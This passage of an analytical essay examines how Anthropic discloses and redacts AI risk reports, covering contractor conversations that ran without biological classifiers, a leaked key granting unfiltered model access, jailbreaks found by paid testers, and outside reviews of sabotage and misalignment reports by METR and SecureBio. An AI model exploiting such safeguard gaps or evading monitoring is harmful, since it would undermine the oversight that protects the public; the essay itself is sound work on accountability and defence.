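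Anthropic has since shown that it can disclose internal disagreement. For the August report, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the section on misalignment (the danger that a model acts on harmful goals of its own) for errors, omissions and excessive redactions. Anthropic published the resulting review. According to The Next Web, the review described the decision to raise the risk rating in that section as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident when it could have published a more abstract version. A review by the company's own product is not independent, but the disclosure did no obvious harm. It would be just as safe to publish that a decision about biological risk was contested, or that a redaction in that section was excessive.

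### The contractor conversations

Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. In the August report, it disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that the traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

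The vendors had vetted the workers, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated misusers CB-1 covers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record-keeping, so nobody could review the conversations without returning to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search for harmful biological content in everything the workers had typed. Staff then read a small part of what it flagged.

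| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system | 757 | None reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were possibly dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

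Reading all 62 unexplained transcripts was the right priority, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention than they got. Red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so a misuser among them would be hard to spot. Anthropic noted that before April a person with bad intentions could probably have got such a job. If all 30 sampled transcripts were innocent, as many as 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts could still have been misuse, at 95% confidence. The true number may well be zero, but staff could have removed the doubt by reading the other 348. The Next Web's account gives no estimate of how many harmful conversations the search missed.

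After the discovery, Anthropic raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It had not considered the contractor system as a source of risk in its February report. A rule about redactions would not have helped readers, because Anthropic had overlooked the gap, not withheld it. The company concluded that other problems of the same kind were now more likely to exist.

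The same report describes a second failure, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic confirmed the problem after an outside tip in April and cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

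thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because Anthropic had volunteered alarming information, but added that this assumes the company is not silently leaving out the worst. Readers have no way to test that assumption from the report alone.

### Why a closed gap is easier to describe

By August, the company had closed the gap that let contractors use the models without filters, so it could publish the cause, the dates and the number of people involved. If it had published the same facts in February, a misuser would have learned that they could get unfiltered access by working as a contractor.

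A gap that one company has closed can still be hazardous to describe if other companies have the same one. Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check their own systems. That is a good reason to publish, but also to warn those developers privately first, since a public report reaches them and potential misusers at the same time. The roughly four months between the repair in April and the report in August left plenty of time for a private warning. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which restrict news of an unfixed weakness to those who need to act on it, would have allowed one.

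Developers can also disclose that a gap is still open. In February, Anthropic wrote that it had fixed all the jailbreaks found by its paid testers except the most recent, which it was still working on. Readers learned that at least one way past the filters existed, but not what it was, who had found it or which questions it worked on. A misuser could learn only that searching for a jailbreak might succeed, which they could already infer from the $45,000 reward. Anthropic could have added how serious it thought the flaw was and how long it expected the fix to take, then described the flaw in the next report once the fix had held up.

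## Can outside reviewers who see the unredacted text vouch for it?

A developer cannot prove to the public that it had a good reason to redact a passage without showing the passage. It can show the full text to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public whether the redactions are fair and whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer can be someone with less to gain than the developer from a reassuring answer.

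Outside review works for hazardous material because the most useful part of the reviewer's answer is very short. A misuser learns almost nothing from "none of the redacted passages affects the conclusion". Separate answers on each passage could reveal more, so a cautious reviewer might give one overall verdict and discuss only the passages where they disagree with the developer.

Anthropic has tried the arrangement several times in 2026, mostly with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

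### METR's four tests for a redaction

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Its redactions raise the same questions as those in biology. Anthropic gave two general reasons for removing text: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal team of critics, Anthropic's technical employees more broadly, and some outside reviewers could read the full text. If that many employees could read it, a few outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement added little risk.

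METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied four tests to the redactions.

| Test | What METR asked | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, in general terms? | Five passages, each marked by a footnote |
| Justification | Do we agree with the published reasons? | Broadly yes. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four and public safety for one. METR would have labelled the last "public safety and operational security". |
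| Balance | Do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? | Disclosing any of the five would cost Anthropic something without telling the public much more about the risk, but Anthropic could publish part of one passage at little cost. |
| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to any of our substantive disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions. |

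The small corrections are reassuring because they show that METR compared each label with the text behind it. METR also noticed that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained none, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. That distinction could matter in a document published to comply with California's law, which lets developers redact trade secrets but has no general exception for commercially sensitive information.

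METR did not identify the passage that Anthropic could have partly published, though giving the footnote's number would have revealed nothing about the content. Readers know that Anthropic withheld slightly more than it needed to, but they can't ask for the missing part.

In its materiality test, METR asked only whether the redactions mattered to its disagreements with Anthropic. A redacted passage could matter just as much to an agreement, if it contained the only good evidence for a claim that METR accepted. METR's overall statement about its conclusions covers that case, but a reviewer who copied only the wording of the test would miss it.

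These findings are also mostly about commercial secrets. The sabotage report had only one redaction for public safety, whereas public safety was the reason for most of the omissions in Anthropic's February argument about known biological and chemical weapons. METR's favourable verdict is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic redacts hazardous material.

### Evidence missing from both documents

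METR's tests apply to passages that Anthropic marked as redacted. Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave those answers out of its report.

Some of the answers changed METR's mind. METR had criticised Anthropic for not analysing why Opus 4.6 helped with AI safety research more readily than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the criticism, but neither organisation published the explanation. METR did at least mark the issue as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can see where its assessment relied on unpublished evidence.

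METR also told readers things that Anthropic's report had not. An automated check for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of the model's training tasks, although Anthropic had done a basic human review of those tasks. One published experiment had methodological problems, and Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than Anthropic reported. METR was therefore slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in the other experiments. The public would not have learned about either problem from a review that only judged redactions.

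### When METR found the argument inadequate

Reviewers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, but METR criticised Anthropic in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI taking over scientific research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

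Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most sceptical answer available was that the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher within three months. The form defined this as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen that answer even if they put the chance at 40%.

METR also found a mistake that no one could have seen without private access. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The system card had already disclosed that five of them first gave more worrying answers and that Anthropic followed up with them. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR judged the published statement inaccurate, and Anthropic was expected to correct it. This is the best evidence from any of these reviews that private access is worth having.

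Anthropic had not asked METR to assess any redactions in this section, so a reviewer limited to redactions would have had nothing to examine. But the section relied heavily on private evidence, and METR could compare Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its internal monitoring with the fuller information it had received. METR found the summaries generally consistent with that information.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A lack of public reports is much less reassuring to reviewers of biological risk, because someone who gets help with a weapon will keep quiet about it, whereas people who automate a field of research are likely to talk.

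METR published two versions of this review on 8 May, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for the corrections it expected, and recommended reading the first. That is good practice, because otherwise a developer can fix a fault after a private warning and the public review will never mention it. The updated sabotage review was also milder than the original, because METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report. METR listed the removed issues in an appendix.

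A smaller problem with publishing two versions is that the reviewer may have read a different text from the one the public gets. METR expected the final research section to match the anticipated changes in content but not necessarily in wording. It promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion.

### The biological sections, with and without access

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the unredacted text of that material. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a list of recommended reading, names Andrew Liu as the author and includes a summary calling the review the first of its kind.

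A biosecurity specialist who has read the redacted passages can answer questions that nobody else outside the company can. For instance, the seventh route in Anthropic's February list of ways to get dangerous help is blank, and a reviewer could write, "We have read the seventh route and think it far less likely than the first." Readers would know how much the gap matters, and someone planning misuse would learn only that one unnamed route is not very promising. If the reviewer thought the route was serious, they would need to choose their words more carefully, but they could still safely write, "Anthropic's verdict depends partly on a passage you cannot read." That statement would be more important to publish than the reassurance.

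In September, another group of outside researchers reviewed Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. They agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons. They also warned that this level of evaluation would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

The group found several weaknesses without any private access. The verdict depended heavily on the subjective opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. On one automated task, the model may have had too small a budget to show what it could do. Its text allowance cost about $50, while people could spend two to three hours on the task, which is worth $300 to $750 at the group's estimate of $150 to $250 an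 hour for a scientist's time.

The same findings show the limits of public evidence. The group could say only that there may have been fewer than ten experts, but anyone with the records could count them. It could suspect that a bigger budget would have raised the model's score, but an evaluator inside the company could rerun the task with one and find out. The group also could not tell whether the experts' written comments supported the conclusion Anthropic drew from them.

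The group was most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of this verdict. For some other dangers, such as the model acting autonomously, Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version before release. The group wanted the same for biology and chemistry, or at least a reviewer who could see all the private data behind the verdict and ask follow-up questions.

### Who chooses the reviewer?

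Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, and experts have questioned how independent such reviews can be, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, adds that they should not depend on it financially or operationally.

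Those are sensible rules, but a reviewer can follow them and still want to be invited back. METR's March account of its review process covers dates, confidentiality and editing but does not mention whether anyone paid for the work. Every review could include a sentence on payment, as scientific papers do.

Independent review is harder to get in biology because specialists are scarce. SecureBio designed a virology test that AI developers use. An undated web page titled *SecureBio*, a weak source, credits it with helping to develop several of the automated biological tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. A reviewer that helped write a test is judging its own work when it decides whether the test is good evidence. Michael Osterholm made a similar complaint in 2012 about the experts who briefed the NSABB on bird flu. Excluding everyone with a connection might leave nobody qualified,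 so the practical remedy is to disclose the connection and ask someone else to assess those tests.

So far the reviewers have tended to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. METR agreed in March and May. According to the contents list of thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR in October questioned the methods behind the August report's section on misalignment but affirmed that the risk was low. The September group, which worked only from public material, also agreed. That is some evidence against attributing the agreement to Anthropic's choice of reviewer, but the group couldn't check the private evidence.

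### The developer's say over the published text

METR's confidentiality agreement for its March review required it to submit its text to Anthropic before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and reported that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail.

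Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so the public would probably have noticed if none had appeared. That discourages an open veto, but a reviewer could still soften its criticism in advance to avoid one.

The same terms applied to METR's latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported that Anthropic could veto or redact the text but made no redactions, and that METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

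Future reviews by METR should be freer. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes concerns among researchers that AI companies could influence reviews through publication limits and control over access. NDTV adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as its negotiations went on. The second point comes from an unnamed source. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access:

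| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Much the same as the second tier |

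In the third tier, METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the withheld information. According to Clubic, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. This is a large improvement on a veto because it lets Anthropic protect secrets without letting it suppress METR's opinions.

The arrangement works less well for biology. METR has the strongest right to publish but has said it lacks biological expertise. SecureBio has that expertise but needs permission to publish. SecureBio is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report on those terms, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

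Anthropic has a good reason to check a biological review before publication, because a specialist who explains why a redaction matters could easily reveal what was redacted. But a right to remove hazardous details would address that danger, and METR's terms already include one. Control over the whole review also lets a company block criticism that contains nothing hazardous. Even if Anthropic never blocks such criticism, readers of SecureBio's next review won't be able to tell.

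### How much can a reviewer check?

METR sent Anthropic its first draft two weeks after receiving the sabotage report. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March, METR submitted an updated review the next day, and METR published both reviews on 12 March. The review of the research section took about nine weeks from start to publication. Customers were already using Opus 4.6 before either review appeared, so neither could have informed the decision to release it. A review that appears after release can still improve later reports and decisions.

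METR's new access removes part of the delay. Six of its employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, so they can investigate a problem before anyone writes a report about it. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The exclusion of legally privileged material could matter after an accident, when a company's lawyers are likely to handle much of the discussion.

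Six evaluators may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will miss whatever they don't reach. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get bigger teams and a process refined over decades. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that the bank cannot replace. Krell's industry sells security testing, so he has an interest in promoting it, but his point about numbers is fair. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement without reservation.

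The contractor failure shows why access to a company's systems is more useful to reviewers than access to its unredacted text. Anthropic had not noticed that the filters were off for contractors, so a reviewer could have read every redacted word of the February report's biological sections and found all the redactions fair without learning of the problem. To find the gap, someone had to ask which conversations the filters covered and check the answer against the company's records.

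### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's policy on risk reports does not firmly commit it to an outside review of every report. Under the version introduced in February 2026, the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. thezvi thought the whole document was a plan of action that Anthropic could change at any time, not a set of commitments. Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is also voluntary. Illinois law will require audits starting in 2028.

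By August, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, the power to demand an outside audit of a risk report. The Next Web reported that month that the trust had not yet used this power. The chemical and biological chapter would be a good one to audit first, particularly if the trustees also chose the auditor and let it publish its findings without the company's approval.

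## Can a system card explain a safety review as a biosecurity body would?

Most outside reviews of AI models appear after release, so readers judging a new model usually have only the developer's system card. Several writers have suggested that developers could learn from biosecurity how to explain their safety decisions, but ordinary biosecurity practice would set a low standard. After the bird flu dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine worrying papers. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies that the committee had asked authors for changes but had rejected no papers over biosafety or biosecurity. His statement gives the outcomes but not the reasons. The NSABB's report of April 2012 is a better standard for a system card because it gives the board's test, its votes and the arguments on both sides.

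### Who has proposed the comparison, and who has resisted it

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommended a category for AI research similar to DURC, with stricter publication requirements for riskier papers. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) rewrote the NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiment for language models. Some categories translate easily. For example, work that makes a vaccine less effective becomes work that outpaces defences such as watermarks and fact-checking tools. Others barely translate, and the category for changing which species a pathogen infects becomes a point about how cheaply people can copy a model.

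Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful generative AI should count as DURC. This loses the main advantage of the biological category, which selects a small number of projects for close review. If every powerful model qualifies, no one can use the label to identify which releases most need explaining.

They acknowledge other difficulties. DURC rules work mainly through government funding, which the large AI developers do not depend on, and these companies also have risky products to promote. Weighing risks against benefits was already contentious for bird flu research, and it is harder for a model with no particular purpose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still favour the label, partly for its symbolic and political value.

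Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that any other field's disclosure norms will suit AI. They ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders, which depends heavily on whether defenders can fix the problem. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

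Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research results, code and trained models. Their warning applies strongly to the evidence in a safety review but has little bearing on whether a developer should publish a vote.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison works best for the parts of a review that concern people and choices, such as the criteria, the rejected options, the dissent and the conditions. The criteria are similar enough in both fields that a biosecurity panel could use Google's list of what it considers before sharing research. That list, quoted in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), covers the scale of the benefit and the downside, the nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for reducing harm.

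Some researchers already borrow from biosecurity. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites "informed openness", a principle it attributes partly to the NSABB, to justify its publication, and it reports combined results without operational detail. Navaie draws a similar distinction with the example of drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols, statistical plans and data on side effects.

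### Where it strains

AI developers review their own products, and biosecurity also relies on self-review. US policy has long left much of the work of spotting dangerous research to the scientists who do it and their institutions. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories told the National Academies that enthusiasm can lead researchers to exaggerate the benefits of their work, while a lack of information about adversaries leads them to discount the risks. But a biologist usually also faces a funder who can refuse to pay for the work and an editor who can refuse to publish it. An AI developer can be the researcher, funder, reviewer and publisher at once, and it earns money from the release.

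For this reason, someone other than the developer should write at least the part of the explanation that assesses whether the evidence supports the decision. The developer has to write the reasons for its decision because nobody else knows them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for evaluators who work inside a company. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, while the developer would say which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out. MCNAIR, the outside group that checked Anthropic's September verdict, also wanted third parties to help develop new tests (*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*).

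Commercial secrecy creates a different problem. Biologists have trade secrets too, and the July 2026 US policy protects them. In a system card, however, one paragraph can easily contain both a commercial secret and a hazard. A description of how testers enhanced a model might help a competitor and a misuser equally. An outside reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can read a trade secret at little risk to the public, so commercial secrecy is a reason to disclose privately and seldom a reason to tell nobody. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies redact sensitive information that is not core to the results. That rule works well for trade secrets but less well for hazards, because the dangerous passage may be the most important evidence in the report.

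The best argument for disclosing less is that the hazard may be an ability of a model already in use. Someone who wanted to misuse the bird flu papers would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas someone who learns from a system card that a model is unusually good at one kind of laboratory work can try the model the same day. The developer should therefore report the general level of ability and leave out the particular strength. Unlike a journal, a developer can also change its product after publication, by tightening a filter or withdrawing the model, so it should date its statements about safeguards and amend the card when the safeguards change.

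Publishing test questions spoils them for testing later models, so they need a different channel from virus papers, whose findings are just as true after publication. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing combined results and giving the detailed evidence to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of tests on how AI agents handle biosecurity risks, roughly follows that pattern by publishing two paired examples and restricting access to the full set of 107. The two examples show readers what the questions look like, but a developer could choose the two that make its tests look best. An outside reviewer could pick them at random instead.

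Computer security is a better guide than biosecurity for disclosing a weak safeguard. A way around the filter on a hosted model resembles a software flaw, because the company can change the filter centrally and protect every copy at once. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often helps defenders under these conditions, once the company has had time to prepare a repair. The developer should first tell the people who can fix the weakness, and then tell the public.

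Schedules also differ. The NSABB took about five months to settle its advice on two papers, and the new US review body will normally have up to 90 days to review each project. Anthropic published at least five system cards in the 117 days from 28 May to 22 September 2026, or about one every four weeks. If each model had needed a 90-day review, about three would have been under review at any time. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses time pressure in a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

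Anthropic saves time partly by comparing new models with earlier ones. In May, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and therefore gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8. A reader who wants the full reasons for the July decision has to consult at least two other cards. Frequent releases are a reason to publish both a periodic report with the full reasoning and a short account in each card of what has changed. The short account should compare the new model with a fixed earlier one, so that small increases in risk cannot accumulate unnoticed.

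### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The biosecurity comparison fits these open-weight releases better than hosted models. Nobody can take back a published virus paper, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that open-weight releases are often irreversible too.

Suppose a model would stay useful to a misuser for five years, and someone discovers a dangerous ability three months after its release. A company that hosts the model can block the ability or withdraw the model, so the danger lasts about three months. If the weights are open, the company can't do either to copies people have already downloaded, so the danger lasts the full five years, 20 times as long. These times are invented, but they show why an explanation is more useful before an open-weight release than after it.

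Outsiders who have a model's weights can run their own tests, including secret ones, without asking the developer, so they depend less on its account of the evidence. They still need the developer's reasons for releasing the model, while that decision can still change. An open-weight developer could publish its explanation several weeks before release, let a vetted group test the model, and answer objections in that time. The conditions worth publishing are those it meets before release, such as testing what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards, because a promise to monitor users means little when they can run the model on their own computers.

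OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake text. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students replicated and published a version of the model to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different people benefit from different parts of a release. Capable researchers can rebuild a model from a paper, while the weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train one. So the delay still kept the weights from people without the students' skill or resources, until someone else published them.

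The case for saying less about specific weaknesses is strong after the release, because the developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### A specimen passage

The model and reviewer in the passage below are both invented. The model is Alder 2, which its developer hosts on its own servers, and the reviewer is Harrow Biosecurity. The numbers match the notes in the table.

> (1) Four of our biosecurity staff and two outside virologists reviewed the test results, and our head of safety made the decision.
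>
> (2) On 2 March, before testing began, we published a rule that a score above 50% on our private virology test would require our stronger safeguards.
>
> (3) We considered release with standard safeguards, release with stronger safeguards, release to vetted laboratories only, and a two-month delay.
>
> (4) We chose general release with stronger safeguards, because our rule required them and most reviewers thought they would be enough. (5) Two of the six reviewers preferred the delay, because they had only nine days to study the results.
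>
> (6) By 30 November we will repeat the test with more effort to draw out the model's best performance, and we will limit access to vetted laboratories if the model scores above 75%.
>
> (7) Alder 2 answered 61% of 190 questions correctly (95% confidence interval: 54% to 68%), and practising virologists averaged 58%.
>
> (8) *We redacted one paragraph here, on the kind of laboratory work the model did best, for public safety. We will reconsider this redaction on 1 March 2027.*
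>
> Statement by Harrow Biosecurity: "(9) We read the full text and chose which test records to inspect. (10) The redacted paragraph makes the case for delay slightly stronger, but it does not change our view that the decision was reasonable. (11) The developer paid us a fixed fee and could not veto this statement."

| Sentence | What a reader can check | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
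| 1. Reviewers | Whether their fields suit the subject, and who had the final say | Their ability, and their freedom to object |
| 2. Criteria | The rule and its date, from the earlier publication | That nobody had already run the test privately |
| 3. Options | Whether an obvious alternative is missing | That the developer considered each one seriously |
| 4. Judgement | Whether the choice follows the published rule | That the stronger safeguards work |
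| 5. Dissent | Whether nine days seems long enough | That the summary is fair to the two dissenters |
| 6. Conditions | Whether a new score appears on time, and whether access changes if it is above 75% | That the testers really try harder |
| 7. Evidence | That the score is clearly above 50% but may be no better than the virologists' average | The quality of the questions and the marking |
| 8. Redaction | What kind of material is missing, and whether the developer reconsiders on time | That the paragraph would be dangerous to publish |
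| 9. Reviewer's access | Whether the reviewer saw more than the public | That the records were complete |
| 10. Materiality | Which side of the argument the missing paragraph supports | The reviewer's judgement |
| 11. Independence | Whether the payment or terms gave the developer control | That the reviewer was not hoping for more work |

Readers learn only from the tenth sentence that the missing paragraph helps the dissenters. "The redaction does not affect the conclusion" would also be true, but it would leave that out. However, the fuller wording also confirms that the model's strength is serious enough to matter, so the reviewer would have to check that this gives a misuser no useful lead.

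The label in the eighth sentence is also more informative than some real ones. The table of contents in an Anthropic risk report lists an item called only "Appendix redacted", between sections on protection levels and the security of model weights. Readers can see from the list that an appendix is missing, but not what it was about.

Navaie would go further than the specimen and publish the names of the people who approved the redaction. Critics could appeal, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would review the decision. Publishing the approvers' names would make them personally accountable, though a developer might reasonably withhold the names if staff faced threats.

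### Would such passages become boilerplate?

A developer could paste the same passage into every card and change only the model's name. Navaie warns that even well-written obligations can become checklist-filling. Biosecurity has had a related problem. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that the NSABB's recommendations had no lasting impact on science, partly because biologists could hardly apply phrases such as "highly unlikely but still credible" in their work.

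Some repetition between system cards is useful, because standard phrases about the hazard reveal less than free prose and the criteria should stay much the same from one model to the next. The votes, scores, reasons for dissent and deadlines should usually change. A reader can replace the new model's name with the previous one's and check whether sentences 4 to 7 would still be true. If they would, the developer has probably explained very little about the new decision.

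Someone also has to compare the passage with the developer's records. Navaie proposes spot audits and a lottery to choose which claims get independent checks. If auditors checked a random tenth of passages and always recognised false text, a developer that copied false text into ten cards would have a 65% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At its recent pace, Anthropic would publish ten cards in less than a year.

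### Would developers publish only flattering reasons?

It is harder to stop a developer from disclosing a harmless disagreement and leaving out an embarrassing one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites research showing that voluntary cybersecurity disclosures are often incomplete, and that formal reporting rules can make them more specific and useful. Charnock and colleagues warn of possible pressure to omit a near miss because it caused no harm. They also point to weaknesses in recent practice. METR acknowledged that one of its reports on several developers omitted some context without marking each omission. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI, the agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

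A fixed list of questions would help, because a developer could no longer hide a fact by omitting it. If one question is whether anyone proposed a delay, the developer must answer "no one" or describe the proposal. An employee could expose a false answer, and a false answer about how the developer manages catastrophic risk could break California's law. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, has questions about developers' unpublished results, including those from tests on earlier versions of a model.

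*Evaluation Cards* also mentions cryptographic commitments, which can show that a developer did not rewrite its rule after seeing the score. Before testing, the developer writes down its pass marks and planned tests, adds a long random string, and uses a program to turn the document into a short code. It publishes only the code. Later it gives the document to an outside reviewer, who runs the same program and gets a different code if even one character has changed. Without the random string, a reader could guess likely pass marks, calculate the code for each guess and look for a match. A developer could still publish ten codes and later reveal only the document that best suits its results, so the reviewer should insist on seeing all ten.

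These methods cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Managers might reject a delay because a competitor is about to release a model, then list only safety arguments in the system card. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators attend important meetings, where they might hear the real reason. They admit that employees could respond by holding sensitive discussions where evaluators cannot observe them.
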